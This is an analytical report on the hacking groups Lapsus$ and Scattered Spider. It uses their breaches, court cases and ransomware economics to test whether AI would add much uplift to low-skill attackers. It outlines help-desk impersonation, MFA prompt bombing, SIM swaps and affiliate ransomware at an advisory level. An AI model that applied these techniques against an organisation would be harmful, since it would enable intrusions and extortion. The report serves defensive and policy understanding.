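# Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider as evidence that low-skill attackers already cause great damage

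## The two groups and the argument built on them

Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider are two loose groups of hackers, most of them teenagers or young adults, who since 2021 have broken into some of the best-defended companies in the world. They got in largely by deceiving employees, and they bought from other criminals much of what they could not make themselves. One argument about artificial intelligence is that if people with little technical skill already do this much damage, AI that provides such skill may add less danger than many fear. The same break-ins also support the opposite worry, that anything that increases the number of such groups is dangerous.

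### Lapsus$, Scattered Spider and The Com

Lapsus$ surfaced in the second half of 2021 and stayed active until late 2022. The fullest official account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), written by a panel of US officials and industry experts. The panel counted eight to ten known members as of April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil. British police had arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 in March 2022, according to *Who is Lapsus$?*, a profile from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers. The group broke into Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung, among others, took data (often source code) and threatened to publish it unless the victim paid. Its motives are less clear. Lapsus$ said it was after money, but it rarely pursued its demands, and it ran a public channel on the messaging app Telegram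 where tens of thousands of followers could vote on the next target. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reviewed leaked chats in which the group's teenage leader cared far more about obtaining big technology companies' source code than about ransoms. The attack on Brazil's health ministry in December 2021 may have been motivated by opposition to the country's pandemic policy.

Scattered Spider dates from about May 2022. Its members are mostly teenagers and young adults in the United States and Britain, and they want money. A standard description of the group is *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, updated in July 2025 with Canadian, Australian and British agencies. The group steals a large company's data and threatens to release it, and sometimes also encrypts the company's systems. It began with telecommunications firms and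 became famous in 2023 for intrusions at Las Vegas casinos. In *Four Key Players Drive Scattered Spider*, Uren (2025) counts hundreds of victim companies since 2022 and attributes to the group a run of attacks in 2025 on retailers, then insurers, then airlines.

Both groups draw members from The Com, short for The Community, which the FBI describes as a mainly English-speaking, international web of online networks with many members who are minors. Officials cited by CyberScoop say it has thousands of members, typically between 11 and 25 years old. In a companion notice, the FBI divides The Com into Hacker Com, In Real Life Com and Extortion Com. It says people often take part in more than one and keep contacts across them in case someone's skills prove useful. Thalha Jubair is an example of the overlap between Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider. A British court sentenced him in 2026 for the 2024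 attack on Transport for London. The authorities described him as a member of Scattered Spider, and press coverage of the sentence also called him a member of Lapsus$.

In August 2025 the name Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters appeared, which combines the two groups' names with that of ShinyHunters, a group that steals large customer databases. The people behind it announced on Telegram that members of all three had joined together, and they claimed to have stolen more than a billion customer records from companies that use Salesforce's software. It is hard to tell how far the groups merged. In November 2026, after Jordan detained a teenager known online as Rey, one of the Telegram channel's administrators, people claiming to speak for ShinyHunters wrote on a leak site that he had worked with the group and then gone his own way.

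It is safer, then, to treat both names as labels for shifting circles of people. Lapsus$ chose its own name, but security companies coined the names for Scattered Spider, each for the pattern of activity it saw. The FBI and CISA advisory lists six others, among them Octo Tempest, Muddled Libra and Oktapus. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard conflicting views from experts about which attacks belonged to Lapsus$, so it widened its study to neighbouring groups, including 0ktapus, the advisory's "Oktapus". The official review of Lapsus$ is therefore partly a review of Scattered Spider, and the two cases are less independent as evidence than one would assume from their separate names.

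Even the size of Scattered Spider depends on who is counted. An FBI official put it at about 1,000 people in 2024, while researchers at the security firms Halcyon and CrowdStrike say two to four people direct the work. Uren had earlier compared the group to Hollywood rather than a single film studio, because its members share techniques and team up for particular projects. The newer estimates suggest that a few people within that community direct the major attacks.

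### How such an attack works

Most of these intrusions begin with social engineering, which means deceiving people to get into a system. A favourite target is the help desk, whose staff reset passwords and restore access for employees, and often work for an outside contractor. The FBI and CISA describe a method that takes several phone calls. The attackers first call to learn what information a password reset requires. They then gather that information about one employee from social media, leaked databases and further calls. Finally, they pose as that employee and ask the help desk to reset the password and move the employee's second login factor to a phone the attackers control.

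That second factor is part of multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires another proof besides the password, such as a texted code, a tap on a phone prompt or a hardware key. Attackers can get around the weaker kinds. They may send an employee repeated prompts, sometimes late at night, until the employee taps "accept". Or they carry out a SIM swap, in which they get a phone company to move the victim's number to their own SIM card so that they receive the victim's calls and login codes. Phone companies make the same change legitimately for customers who switch phones. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Lapsus$ offered insiders at telecommunications companies as much as $20,000 a week to perform SIM swaps for the group.

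Attackers can buy much of what else they need. Initial access brokers break into networks or steal logins and sell the access, so a crew can buy a contractor's working password instead of making phone calls to get one. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. In ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply this software to other criminals, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks and give the developers a share of the ransom. Scattered Spider worked with the ALPHV ransomware business in 2023 and had moved to a brand called DragonForce by 2025.

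A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about, and so hasn't fixed, when attackers use it. Some of the attackers the Board studied exploited software flaws, but the researchers it consulted saw only well-known ones whose available fixes the victims had not yet installed.

### The argument and its opposite

Since soon after Lapsus$ appeared, people have described these attackers as formidable but not advanced. Security specialists call a well-resourced, usually state-backed intruder an advanced persistent threat, or APT. In April 2022 an executive whose company had just dealt with Lapsus$ told KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that "Advanced Persistent Teenagers" would be a better name for the group. The executive said they were not elite hackers, "just damn persistent". The researcher Allison Nixon's term "new persistent threats" also plays on APT and deliberately omits "advanced",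 as Next Big Idea Club's *Meet the Teenage Hackers Reshaping Cybercrime* explains.

Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. The attackers had little technical skill.
2. They did great damage all the same.
3. Deception and purchased services supplied what they lacked.
4. So technical skill is not what limits attacks of this kind.
5. So AI that supplies technical skill will change little.

Good sources support the premises. ISACA finds "nothing very sophisticated" in any of the Lapsus$ methods and repeats the label "script kiddies", meaning unskilled people who run tools that others wrote. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, uses the same label in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*. Joyce (2023), a member of the review board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* that the groups beat very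 well-defended companies with surprisingly inexpensive and familiar techniques. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) uses the phrase "relatively non-complex".

The conclusions are harder to defend. Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider are famous because they succeeded. Thousands of people in The Com can reach the same brokers, rented ransomware and help desks, yet a few crews seem to account for the intrusions that make headlines. Those crews must have something most of the others lack, and it may well be a kind of skill.

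Extending the argument to AI also requires a claim about marginal uplift, the extra harm attackers can do with AI compared with what they could do without it. The harm they already do does not determine that uplift. If such crews cause a billion dollars of losses a year without AI, AI could add ten million dollars or five billion. The amount depends on which parts of the attack AI helps with, and how much. A system that only writes attack code would be little help on the phone to a help desk, but one that places the calls itself, a thousand at a time, could help far more.

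Amit Yoran, then chief executive of the security firm Tenable, drew the opposite lesson before a US House committee in 2022. KrebsOnSecurity reported that he testified that a group of teenagers with only $25,000 had got into organisations with mature security, and asked what attackers with more money and a clearer mission could do to critical infrastructure. In README's *Lapsus$ breaks windows instead of picking locks, and that terrifies cybersecurity experts*, Bob Rudis of the security firm Rapid7 warned that 10 to 12 groups could follow the same path within three years. Scattered Spider appeared at about the same time. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked how well-funded security programmes would hold up against organised crime syndicates and states if a loose group that included several juveniles could breach them.

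On this view, the number of capable crews limits the damage, so anything that turns more would-be attackers into capable crews is dangerous, including AI. Both sides agree on what happened but disagree about what is scarce. AI matters a great deal if thousands of hangers-on need only a little technical help to become competent, but less if what they lack is nerve, patience and a convincing voice on the phone, unless AI can provide those too.

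### Skill, impact and nation-state capability

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "skill", which covers three abilities, and an attacker may have one without the others. Technical invention is the ability to find new flaws or write new attack software. Competent use of existing tools is the ability to move through a company's network with software that others made. This takes some knowledge of where passwords are left exposed and how cloud accounts work. Skill with people is the ability to persuade a stranger on the phone, and to recruit and direct accomplices.

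The label "low-skill" is fair in that the attackers whom the Cyber Safety Review Board studied generally built no tools of their own. It less clearly fits how they used tools. Researchers told the board that the groups often mixed simple methods with advanced technical knowledge, and the FBI calls Hacker Com a community of "technically sophisticated" criminals. According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider members who get into a victim's cloud database often run thousands of queries at once to copy as much as they can.

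The best of these attackers are plainly good at manipulating people. Uren quotes a 2023 analysis by Coveware, a firm that helps ransomware victims, which found the same two or three callers again and again in recordings from its clients' help desks. John Hultquist of Mandiant, Google's security arm, considers many of the people in this market replaceable but grants that some are "uniquely skilled" at social engineering. If so, Scattered Spider partly made up for its lack of invention with a rare talent, and calling the group unskilled hides that.

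"Impact" also has several meanings. It can mean money lost to ransoms, repairs and missed sales, or disrupted services, as when travellers could not retrieve their vaccination certificates after the attack on Brazil's health ministry. It can also mean strategic harm, which is lasting damage to a country's security or position, as when a foreign intelligence service reads officials' messages for years. An attack can cause much of one kind of harm and little of the others. Lapsus$ embarrassed very large companies by leaking their source code, but the chair and deputy chair of the Cyber Safety Review Board distinguished it from the ransomware groups that cost the world economy billions. The claim of great financial damage rests more on Scattered Spider.

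Comparisons with states usually refer to strategic harm. "Nation-state capability" normally means using zero-days, staying undetected in a victim's network for a long time, and gaining access to unusually well-protected targets. A London School of Economics guide (LSE, 2024) defines an advanced persistent threat by ample funding, sophisticated methods and long-term hidden access. According to Communications of the ACM, such attackers find zero-days themselves or buy them. The executive told KrebsOnSecurity that states want long-term strategic access, whereas Lapsus$ asked what it could get from two or three accounts in the next six hours.

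Some specialists think the distinction between advanced persistent threats (APTs) and cybercriminals has weakened. *Why Biasing Advanced Persistent Threats over Cybercrime is a Security Risk*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that tactics once reserved for states are now common among criminals and just as devastating. Robert Lipovsky of the security firm ESET told a conference in 2026 that people now attach the APT label to almost anything, as Shipley (2026) reports in *Researcher Says "APT" Label No Longer Reflects the Threat Landscape*. By the older criteria, though, Lapsus$ was less capable than a state. Researchers did not see it use any zero-days, and it announced its break-ins on social media. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that when Lapsus$ tried to take over phone accounts belonging to FBI and Defense Department personnel, extra protections on those accounts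 stopped it.

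## What the US government review of Lapsus$ found

The Cyber Safety Review Board dated its report on Lapsus$ 24 July 2023, and the Department of Homeland Security released it on 10 August, according to the legal blog Workplace Privacy Report. The report contains evidence for and against calling these attackers low-skill, but the way the Board gathered that evidence limits how strongly it supports either view.

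### How the Board worked

The Board consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals, including victims, security companies, police and independent researchers, and drew on about 130 public sources. It gave priority to first-hand accounts. It could not make anyone answer, and some known victims of Lapsus$ declined to take part. The chair and deputy chair wrote that these refusals restricted what the Board could learn, and asked Congress for a limited subpoena power.

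Besides Lapsus$ and 0ktapus, the Board's findings cover the ransomware affiliate group Yanluowang, the data extortion group Karakurt, the Lapsus$ splinter Nwgen Team and two unidentified groups allied with Lapsus$ members. The Board did not try to settle who carried out each attack. It usually calls all of these groups "threat actors" and names a specific one only where it sees a reason to, so its statements about what "the threat actors" could do may describe people who never belonged to Lapsus$.

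The Board also left most victims unnamed. It identified a company only if the company agreed or a public source had already named it. But its footnotes cite news articles and company statements whose titles often reveal the victim, so readers can match many of the anonymous examples to known breaches. The quantities in the Board's list of thefts may be unreliable, because the list mixes press reports, victims' disclosures and the attackers' own boasts. According to one entry, the attackers took more than 10 petabytes from a telecommunications provider, over 60,000 times what they leaked from Nvidia. The footnote cites only a security company's blog post, and it is hard to believe that a small group copied and stored so much.

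### Four breaches

Okta runs the login systems of many other companies, so an intruder who controlled its tools might also reach its customers. In January 2022 the attackers targeted Okta through Sitel, an outside firm that handled customer support. The timeline that Okta (2022) published in March begins with the attackers failing to get into an Okta account because its owner did not accept a login prompt. Okta's security team escalated the alert at 23:46 on 20 January, and the service desk suspended the account 42 minutes later.

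The attackers controlled one Sitel engineer's workstation for 25 minutes on 21 January. Okta discovered only two months later that they had taken screenshots, and it then warned that the breach might affect up to 366 customers, the number whose accounts Sitel support engineers had opened during a five-day window. When Okta (2022) closed its investigation in April, it put the number at two. The attackers had also seen some information in Okta's internal chat and ticketing tools, but they had not managed to reset a password, change a setting or log in directly to any Okta account. Okta reported no ransom demand and gave no figure for its losses, but it ended its relationship with Sitel.

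The Cyber Safety Review Board's report makes the breach look somewhat worse. One entry, which the footnotes link to Okta, lists applications containing source code and customer data among those the attackers reached. Another footnote cites press coverage of a spreadsheet of accounts that they found. Even so, the fall from 366 customers to two is a reason to be cautious about first estimates, which usually measure what an intruder could have accessed.

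Nvidia, the chipmaker, discovered its breach on 23 February 2022. In a statement carried by Cybersecurity Dive (2022), the company said the attackers had stolen employees' credentials and some proprietary information but had used no ransomware. It said the breach was unlikely to disrupt its business, and did not explain how the attackers got in. Lapsus$ claimed to have a terabyte of data and released about 150 gigabytes. The stolen data included two code-signing certificates, which are used to verify that a program comes from its stated maker. Criminals later used them to sign malware.

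Lapsus$ threatened to publish Nvidia's confidential data unless the company issued an update removing a limit on cryptocurrency mining. When that failed, the group offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. The Board could not establish whether Lapsus$ made any money from the offer.

In March 2022, Lapsus$ announced that it had broken into Microsoft, and it published about 37 gigabytes of what it said was source code from more than 250 projects. Microsoft acknowledged the claim but did not confirm the theft. Its investigation found that the attackers had compromised a single account with limited access and that no customer data was involved. The company said it does not rely on keeping its code secret for security. It did not say how the attackers gained access to the account, only that their tactics matched the group's usual ones, and it described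 no ransom demand. Microsoft's staff were already investigating the account when Lapsus$ boasted about the break-in. The boast prompted them to act faster, and they cut the attackers off mid-operation.

The Uber breach of September 2022 is the clearest example of an attacker buying access. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), malware had infected a contractor's personal device, and the attacker probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web. The attacker tried to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, until the contractor accepted one. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and gained wide permissions in Uber's internal tools. The attacker may have gained those permissions with a privileged password that, according to a footnote in the Board's report, someone had left inside a script on a poorly configured shared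 drive.

With that access the attacker downloaded some internal chat messages and invoice information, posted a message to the whole company and made some internal sites display a graphic image. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems behind its apps or its databases of sensitive customer information, and its public services kept running. Its update mentions no ransom demand. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that prosecutors put the damage to Uber at nearly $3 million.

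### Arrests and court findings

The arrests of March 2022 did not immediately stop Lapsus$. Within a week the group announced that it was "back from vacation" and posted a screenshot of newly stolen data. London police charged two juveniles on 1 April and arrested a 17-year-old from Oxfordshire in September, and Brazilian police arrested another suspected member in October. The FBI saw no Lapsus$ activity after September 2022 and thought the arrests were the likely reason. If so, the group depended on a few people whom others in its circle did not readily replace, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone could have carried out its attacks.

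One of those people, Arion Kurtaj, attacked Uber as part of a spree. He was on police bail for earlier offences when he broke into the fintech company Revolut, where he accessed the information of about 5,000 customers, and then into Uber two days later. He next broke into Rockstar Games, the developer of Grand Theft Auto, and messaged all its staff, threatening to release the source code of the next game. He worked from a hotel room with an Amazon Fire Stick plugged into the television, according to The Record's *Autistic teen behind spate of Lapsus$ hacks sentenced to indefinite hospital stay*.

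Psychiatrists found Kurtaj unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts, not whether he was guilty. In August 2023, after two months at Southwark Crown Court, the jurors found unanimously that he had carried out 12 offences, according to The Independent's *Teenager who leaked Grand Theft Auto clips in hacking spree given hospital*. The findings against him and a 17-year-old co-defendant covered attacks on Nvidia and on BT's mobile network EE, according to Bloomberg Law's *Teenagers Convicted of Uber and Nvidia Lapsus$ UK Hacks* (2023). The younger defendant's offences were two counts of fraud, two of computer misuse and one of blackmail (City of London Police, 2023). In December 2023, he received a youth rehabilitation order with 18 months of supervision, and Kurtaj received an indefinite hospital order.

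The Fire Stick became the best-known detail of the case. It shows how little equipment such an attack takes, but it is weaker evidence about the attacker's ability. The judge thought Kurtaj remained a high risk to the public because of his skills and his wish to keep committing cybercrime, according to the BBC's *Lapsus$: GTA 6 hacker handed indefinite hospital order*.

### How skilled the attackers were

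The Board found little evidence that the attackers invented new techniques. Researchers did not see them use any zero-days. They generally used tools other people had built, or the administrative software already on the victim's machines, and the Board found nothing new in the servers they attacked from. They sometimes reused servers and addresses against several victims, which made them easier to track. Once inside, they often got further by finding passwords that employees had left in spreadsheets, chat channels and scripts.

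Attackers used money in place of skill at several points. Lapsus$ offered telecommunications insiders $20,000 a week, which was the top of the market, but the Board also heard of shop employees who performed SIM swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000. In discussing the trade in stolen logins, the Board wrote that "low-skill attacks can be initiated for a few thousand dollars" and still work against well-defended organisations. This is probably the strongest sentence in the report for the view that attackers no longer need rare skill. However, it describes only the cost of starting an attack, and a bought password provides only initial access.

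The Board was more impressed by what the attackers did after breaking in. It credited them with an "extensive understanding of post-compromise exploitation techniques", meaning that they knew how to find accounts with more power, move from one system to another and keep their access. One security company estimated that 40 to 60 percent of Lapsus$'s compromises involved exploiting Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's users and computers. The flaws were well known and the tools were public, but a beginner would still struggle to use them inside an unfamiliar corporate network. Some of the attacks were so fast that they appeared automated.

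The attackers also understood their victims' businesses well, to a degree the Board called "remarkable". The best example is the Okta breach, where the Board concluded that the real targets were Okta's customers. To reach them, the attackers had to work out that a support contractor could give them access to Okta, and that Okta could give them access to its customers. Microsoft likewise found that the group studied help desks, team structures and crisis procedures before acting, and had a native English speaker call support staff. Members then joined victims' emergency calls, where they could hear how much the defenders knew.

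The most advanced tools in the report are harder to attribute to Lapsus$. Some attackers disabled security software by loading a flawed but trusted driver, a low-level program with deep access to Windows, but the footnote for that technique cites an article by the security company CrowdStrike about Scattered Spider. An unnamed security company reported that an unnamed group used BlackLotus, malware that runs before the operating system starts. The Board says that some of the groups had better toolkits than others. These examples show what was available to this circle of criminals, but they are little evidence of what a typical Lapsus$ member could do.

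The attackers' youth also doesn't mean they were inexperienced. A researcher told the Board about a Lapsus$ member who had posted on forums about breaking into networks at the age of 11 or 12. Someone like that may have several years of practice by 16. The Board described online forums and games as a pipeline in which young people learn these skills, often starting with cheats for popular video games. The Board's evidence supports a narrower claim than that the attackers were low-skilled. They invented almost nothing, but the successful ones were competent with existing tools and very good at learning how an organisation works.

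### How much damage they did

The Board considered the damage difficult to quantify, and most of the firm figures come from the British court case. The BBC reported that the group's attacks on Uber, Nvidia, Rockstar and others cost the companies nearly $10 million. Rockstar told the court it had spent $5 million and thousands of hours of staff time on recovery, according to TechSpot's *18-year-old hacker behind GTA VI leak sentenced to life in secure hospital*. If the court counted costs consistently, Uber and Rockstar account for about $8 million of the total, and Nvidia and the other companies for about $2 million. Kurtaj's lawyers argued that the success of GTA VI's official trailer showed he had done no serious harm. The judge disagreed and pointed to real victims, both individuals and companies.

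These sums are small for companies of this size, and they leave out much of the damage. The attack on Brazil's health ministry deleted the country's COVID-19 vaccination database, a loss that no British court valued. Lapsus$ drained individuals' cryptocurrency accounts, and in other cases the attackers destroyed victims' cloud systems. Some people in the wider circle harassed the security staff who investigated them, in a few cases by making false emergency calls that sent armed police to the staff's homes. The Board also listed lawsuits, regulatory trouble and lost reputation among the harms, but did not estimate their cost.

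Accounts differ on whether victims paid Lapsus$. The FBI told the Board that it had found no evidence that anyone paid the group a ransom and did not know of the group selling stolen data, though it could not rule out secret payments. A security company said some victims had paid. They may both be right, since the FBI also said that victims sometimes hire private response firms without reporting the attack to it, and those firms could well see payments that the FBI does not. In the EE case, the attackers demanded $4 million and got nothing, according to Information Age's *Teenagers charged over hacking spree*.

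Poor execution probably cost the group money. Its demands were sometimes badly coordinated, and one company received several with different amounts and deadlines. The Board described some thefts as "smash-and-grab" raids that missed more valuable data, and its footnotes cite the Microsoft case as evidence that boasting could lose the attackers their access. Extra protections defeated the group when it went after phone accounts belonging to FBI and Defense Department personnel. The record suggests that the attackers could break into many places but were much worse at profiting once inside. AI help with planning and negotiation might therefore raise the damage from such a group even if its members broke into no more companies than before.

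### Which defences held

The Board found that the organisations that did best had several layers of protection and had rehearsed what to do when one failed. They either repelled the attacks completely or recovered quickly, with little lasting effect on their business. Hardware-backed logins built on the FIDO2 standard proved the most resilient. They use a physical key or a chip in the device that works only with the genuine website, so an employee has no code to read out to a caller. Some companies improved their security with login apps that make the user type in a number shown on the screen. Codes sent by text message or voice call were the weak point, and the Board urged organisations to abandon them.

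Simple approval prompts are fragile because they depend on every employee rejecting every prompt an attacker triggers, and an attacker who keeps trying will sooner or later get one accepted. In the Okta case, the person targeted did not accept a prompt and the attacker stayed out of that account, but in the Uber case the person eventually accepted one and the attacker got in.

Fast detection also helped, as did an emergency channel outside the company's normal systems, where responders could talk without the attackers listening in. Some companies began checking employees' identities by video before resetting their login factors. One trained its support agents with real attempts at phone deception. Expensive security software on employees' computers did not protect their accounts against social engineering, and the Cyber Safety Review Board agreed with several of the experts it heard that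 costly new products cannot replace basic upkeep. In its later summary of the year, the Board wrote that the attacks of September 2023, the month of the casino intrusions, had reinforced these findings.

These findings support the view that weak defences explain much of the damage. Most of the remedies already existed in 2022, and they work much the same way whether the caller is a gifted teenager or a machine. But the Board also found that many organisations struggled to adopt stronger logins because they were awkward to use and disrupted work, so a known remedy could remain unused for years.

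### The attacks missing from the record

The Board selected the victims it approached from companies that had already disclosed an attack. That was a sensible way to learn how the break-ins happened, but not how often attempts failed. A company that turns away a suspicious caller seldom announces it, and may never learn that the caller belonged to Lapsus$. The Board heard about some failures and states that the group did not always succeed, but nobody has a count of attempts.

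The missing number of attempts makes a large difference. Suppose the group breached 40 organisations. If it tried 50, its methods worked four times in five and few companies were safe from it. AI could then do little to improve the success rate, and would add harm mainly by allowing more crews to operate or each crew to take on more targets. If the group tried 4,000, its methods worked once in a hundred, and persistence explains more of its record than talent does. In that case, an AI system that made each attempt nearly effortless could multiply the number of victims without being any more persuasive than the teenagers were.

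The sample is skewed in other ways. It leaves out companies that paid quietly or never noticed the theft, so the true damage could be higher than the public cases suggest. Companies that agreed to talk may have been better prepared, or prouder of their response, than those that refused, which makes the findings about defences less reliable. The Board also studied Lapsus$ because it had broken into famous companies, so groups that tried the same methods and failed had little chance of appearing in the review.

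## Scattered Spider in company filings, court records and the ransomware market

Scattered Spider's damage is easier to measure than that of Lapsus$. Two of its reported victims, the casino companies Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts, told investors what had happened, and prosecutors later traced some of the ransom money. Police have also published figures from inside LockBit, a large ransomware business. They include a count of criminals who tried and earned nothing, which the official review of Lapsus$ lacked.

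### The casino attacks of 2023

The attackers reached Caesars first. According to Caesars Entertainment's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to the US securities regulator, they used social engineering against an outside company that provided IT support. Caesars told the Maine Attorney General that the attackers entered its network on 18 August, and told the Maryland Attorney General that it noticed suspicious activity the next day. The attackers still began copying data, including customers' records, on about 23 August.

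The hackers took Caesars' loyalty programme database. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the programme had more than 65 million members, and the database held driving licence or social security numbers for many of them. The casinos, hotels and betting apps kept running, and Caesars expected no material effect on its finances. In its notice, Caesars mentioned "steps to ensure that the stolen data is deleted" but not a ransom. The usual ransom figure of $15 million comes from the Wall Street Journal, which, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), reported that the hackers demanded $30 million and Caesars paid about half.

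MGM detected intruders on 10 September and shut down many of its systems. Hotel registration, websites, email and some slot machines stopped working, according to Card Player. In October, MGM Resorts (2023) estimated that the attack had cost its properties about $100 million in operating earnings, plus less than $10 million for consultants, lawyers and other advisers. September occupancy was 88 percent, compared with 93 percent a year earlier. The attackers also obtained personal details of people who were customers before March 2019, including some passport and social security numbers.

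The $100 million loss was large, but MGM could bear it. The company expected its insurance to cover the cost, and it still made a net profit of $161 million that quarter, according to CoStar's *MGM Resorts Achieves Regional Rate Revenue Records Despite Cyberattack Setback*. MGM also attributed the disruption to its own decision to shut down systems, which it said kept the attackers away from customers' bank and card details. The loss therefore depends heavily on how much a hotel relies on its computers, and is a poor measure of the attackers' ability.

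More damage did not bring the criminals more income either. Caesars suffered little disruption and reportedly paid $15 million, while MGM lost several times that amount and reported no ransom payment.

Some of the most repeated details come only from the attackers. MGM did not explain in its filing how they got in. The story that they found an employee on LinkedIn and needed only a ten-minute call to the help desk comes from a social media post in which vx-underground, an online malware archive, relayed the attackers' account. Members of Scattered Spider told reporters that they had deceived an outside IT supplier, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Both accounts could be true if the supplier ran the help desk, but both came from people with an interest in making the break-in sound easy. Even if the call did take ten minutes, it would only have given them initial access to MGM's systems.

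It is also less certain who attacked Caesars. Neither company named a culprit, and people claiming to speak for Scattered Spider gave reporters conflicting answers at the time. Krebs on Security calls both incidents ransomware attacks and attributes them to the ALPHV ransomware business, although Caesars reported no encrypted systems. The best link came in September 2025, when British prosecutors told a court that Thalha Jubair had held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency, some of it linked to the casino hacks. If MGM paid nothing, the casino money presumably came from Caesars.

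### What ALPHV supplied and what it left to the affiliate

ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, was a Russian ransomware-as-a-service business. Affiliates of such businesses get supporting tools as well as the ransomware. The U.S. Department of Justice said that Nefilim, a smaller competitor, provided an online control panel and, for each victim, a separate copy of the ransomware with its own decryption key and ransom note. According to a U.S. Department of Justice indictment (2025), ALPHV's operators also provided a cryptocurrency address once a victim agreed to pay, and the money was often then split up and moved through other addresses to hide its origin.

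The affiliate still had to do most of the work of the intrusion. The Record's *DOJ* reports that in nearly all the attacks in the US complaint against Jubair, the hackers called a help desk, obtained a password reset, took over an administrator's account, stole data and then encrypted critical systems. ALPHV's software helped only with the encryption. The earlier steps required someone who could persuade a stranger on the phone and then find the valuable data in an unfamiliar network.

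*Inside LockBit (2025)*, a study of LockBit's finances and its negotiations with victims, describes cases in which encryption failed. Affiliates explained that the victim's defences had blocked it midway or that the victim had stopped it. LockBit had its own ransomware but needed others to get it into networks, and the study notes that the group's advertisements for affiliates extended to people who could provide working logins for remote-access systems.

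How a ransom is divided roughly indicates which part of the work is scarce. LockBit's developers kept 20 percent and the affiliate 80, according to an FBI complaint published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), and Nefilim also charged 20 percent. ALPHV's share of the casino money is unknown and may have been nothing if the Caesars attack involved no encryption. At the LockBit rate, a $15 million ransom would bring the developers $3 million and the affiliate $12 million.

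The affiliates who break in thus keep four times as much of each ransom as the developers who write the software. This may be partly because good intruders are harder to find than good ransomware. But developers may also be content with a fifth because they can supply the same program to a hundred affiliates at little extra cost, and affiliates probably demand more because they take more of the risk of arrest.

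### Cheap tools and uneven earnings

Tools and services were cheap compared with the ransoms. Krebs on Security collected advertisements from accounts that prosecutors or investigators have tied to Jubair. The advertisements offered to forward an AT&T customer's calls for up to $1,200 a line and, for $5,000 or more, to build malware that would hide in the deepest layer of an operating system. These are asking prices, and the seller's claims about the malware may be unreliable. Joining LockBit cost an affiliate thousands of dollars, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024).

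If money could replace skill, most people who paid to join should have earned something. The agency, Britain's lead body against organised crime, identified 194 affiliates who had used LockBit up to February 2024, when police disrupted the business:

| Stage | Affiliates | Share of all 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | 194 | 100% |
| Built an attack | 148 | 76% |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 61% |
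| Apparently received a ransom | 80 | 41% |

Up to 114 affiliates, or 59 percent, apparently never made any money. All the affiliates had access to the same brand and software, so something else explains why 80 of them got paid and the rest didn't.

Skill is the obvious explanation for why some affiliates were never paid, though the figures don't prove it. Some may have joined shortly before the police operation or worked mainly with another ransomware brand. Others may have attacked and negotiated competently but met victims with good backups. The agency also counted affiliates rather than attacks, so someone who was paid once in fifty attempts counts as a success. Even so, 80 paid affiliates is a large number for one business. Renting ransomware did not replace skill, but it probably let many moderately skilled people make money from software they could never have written themselves.

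Those who were paid did not usually get rich. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse (2025)* reports that about 1,700 LockBit attacks in the United States brought in $91 million between January 2020 and May 2023, or about $53,000 per attack, including those that earned nothing. The same paper gives average payouts of about $30,000 for 2024 and $5,000 for 2025, after the police operation.

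Scattered Spider allegedly earned far more per intrusion than LockBit. US prosecutors attribute about 120 intrusions and at least $115 million in ransoms to Jubair and his associates. That is nearly $1 million per intrusion, about 18 times the LockBit average. Two payments, of $25 million and $36.2 million, make up more than half the total. Without them, the average is still about $456,000, more than eight times LockBit's.

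The comparison is rough because prosecutors can count only the intrusions they know about, and Scattered Spider chose much larger companies than the typical LockBit affiliate did. But large companies are harder to break into, and many other criminals presumably wanted to. Both Scattered Spider and LockBit affiliates could rent ransomware, so the gap between them is evidence that the people using it mattered a great deal.

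### What the courts have established

The largest figures come from a case that has not gone to trial. The charges against Jubair, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*, cover May 2022 to September 2025 and include 47 victims in the United States. Victims allegedly paid $115 million to the group as a whole, not to Jubair alone. Prosecutors say that parts of the ransoms from at least five victims went to a server he controlled. Officials seized about $36 million in cryptocurrency from the server in July 2024, and allege that Jubair moved another $8.4 million out during the seizure.

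One of the alleged intrusions was into the US federal courts' computer network. Prosecutors say it began in January 2025, when Jubair called the courts' help desk. The group then got into a federal judge's mailbox and searched it for subpoenas and the words "Scattered Spider", according to The Record. No ransom was at stake, and reading a judge's email about an investigation into the group is closer to espionage than to ordinary extortion.

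The firmest findings concern the attack on Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's public transport. Jubair and Owen Flowers were inside TfL's systems from 31 August to 3 September 2024, and left only when TfL cut off all remote access and its connection to the internet. Flowers had just turned 17, and Jubair was 16 months older. They pleaded guilty on 22 June 2026, the first day of their trial, and in July each received five and a half years in prison. The sentencing remarks in *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) put the cost of repairs at about £25 million, not including protection against future attacks. Intel 471's *Scattered Spider duo sentenced to prison over TfL hack* (2026) gives £29 million for losses and recovery, and Sawyer's *Jail for 'Oliver Twist' hacker* (2026) gives £39 million.

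The prosecution also suggested that closing the transport network could have caused up to £56 billion of damage. The judge called this "highly speculative", because the network had not closed and the two had not intended to close it. He thought they had acted mainly out of "selfish bravado"; Flowers had been broadcasting the hack to a small audience.

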